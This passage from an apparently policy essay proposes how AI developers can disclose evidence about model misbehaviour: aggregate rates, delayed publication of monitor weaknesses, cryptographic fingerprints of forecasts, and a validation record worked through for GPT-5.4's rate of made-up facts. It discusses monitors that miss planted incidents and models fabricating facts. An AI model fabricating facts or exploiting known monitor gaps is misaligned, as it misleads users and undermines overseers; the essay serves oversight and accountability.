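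A federal law could replace some of the state rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz considers the draft stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be better than no federal law.

### What developers can reasonably disclose

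Users' conversations can contain medical details, trade secrets and names, so a developer should not publish them to prove that its forecast was right. It can instead publish counts, such as OpenAI's rates per 100,000 replies, which reveal nothing about any one user. An auditor could read a random sample of the replies inside the company to check whether the grader labelled them correctly.

The argument for commercial secrecy is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. As Anthropic says, details of how a company speeds up its research could help a competitor. A table showing how often a chatbot makes up facts would mostly help a competitor with sales. Developers might reasonably redact the research details and still publish the table.

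Security can justify delaying publication. If a company announces that its monitors miss 40% of planted incidents, an attacker learns that the monitors are weak. The company could give the figure to an auditor at once and publish it after fixing the problem. It can also withhold the forecast at first and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the forecast's text. When the company later releases the forecast, anyone can recalculate the code and check whether the text has changed.

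Cost is a weak objection to grading replies when the misbehaviour is common. Grading 100,000 replies at one cent each would cost $1,000 and find about 100 cases of a misbehaviour that occurs in one reply in 1,000. Anthropic had Claude review about 9.2 million transcripts in its search for break-ins.

EU law offers a way to weigh these interests. Mougan and colleagues explain that a required evaluation must be informative enough to serve its purpose, must be the least burdensome of the equally effective options, and must not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. They count intrusion into the provider's business as a burden, along with money and staff time, and judge the total relative to the provider's size.

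Comparing forecasts of common misbehaviour with the outcomes should usually pass this test, because the comparison uses real conversations and a developer with a grader already has most of the tools it needs. A demand to publish all the evidence behind a judgement about automated research might fail the test if a trusted evaluator could examine the same evidence in private. A small company might need a simpler comparison that covers one or two behaviours.

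### A validation record

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety before the science can support it. She points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

A short validation record would let others check at least some claims. The developer would complete the first part before release and give a copy to an auditor or a public registry. On the agreed date, the developer would fill in the second part, whatever the result. The registry should list every forecast from the start, or a developer could quietly drop the ones that failed.

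The example below uses OpenAI's forecast for made-up facts in GPT-5.4.

| What to record | Completed example |
|---|---|
| **Before the outcome is known** | |
| Model and behaviour | GPT-5.4 makes up facts |
| Uses covered | ChatGPT conversations without attachments, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models |
| Measurement | GPT-5 Thinking labels replies under fixed instructions |
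| Forecast | 127.2 per 100,000 replies |
| Range | Margin for sampling error only |
| Simple alternative forecast | No change from GPT-5.2: 267.7 per 100,000 |
| Period measured | Day 7 to day 21 after release |
| Date and place recorded | Public registration on 6 March 2026; revised on 20 April, one day before the researchers looked at the outcomes |
| Forecaster | OpenAI's own researchers |
| **After the outcome is known** | |
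| Outcome | 322.3 per 100,000 replies |
| Size and direction of error | Actual rate 2.5 times the forecast; optimistic |
| Comparison with the alternative | Worse: the no-change forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.2 |
| Corrections made afterwards | GPT-5.2's rate changed from 74 to 267.7 because of a copying error |
| Likely cause | For the largest errors, mainly a simulation that did not match the live product |
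| Action taken | OpenAI changed the software that generates the simulated replies |
| Information withheld, and why | The conversations, to protect users' privacy |
| Person who checked the outcome | OpenAI's own researchers |
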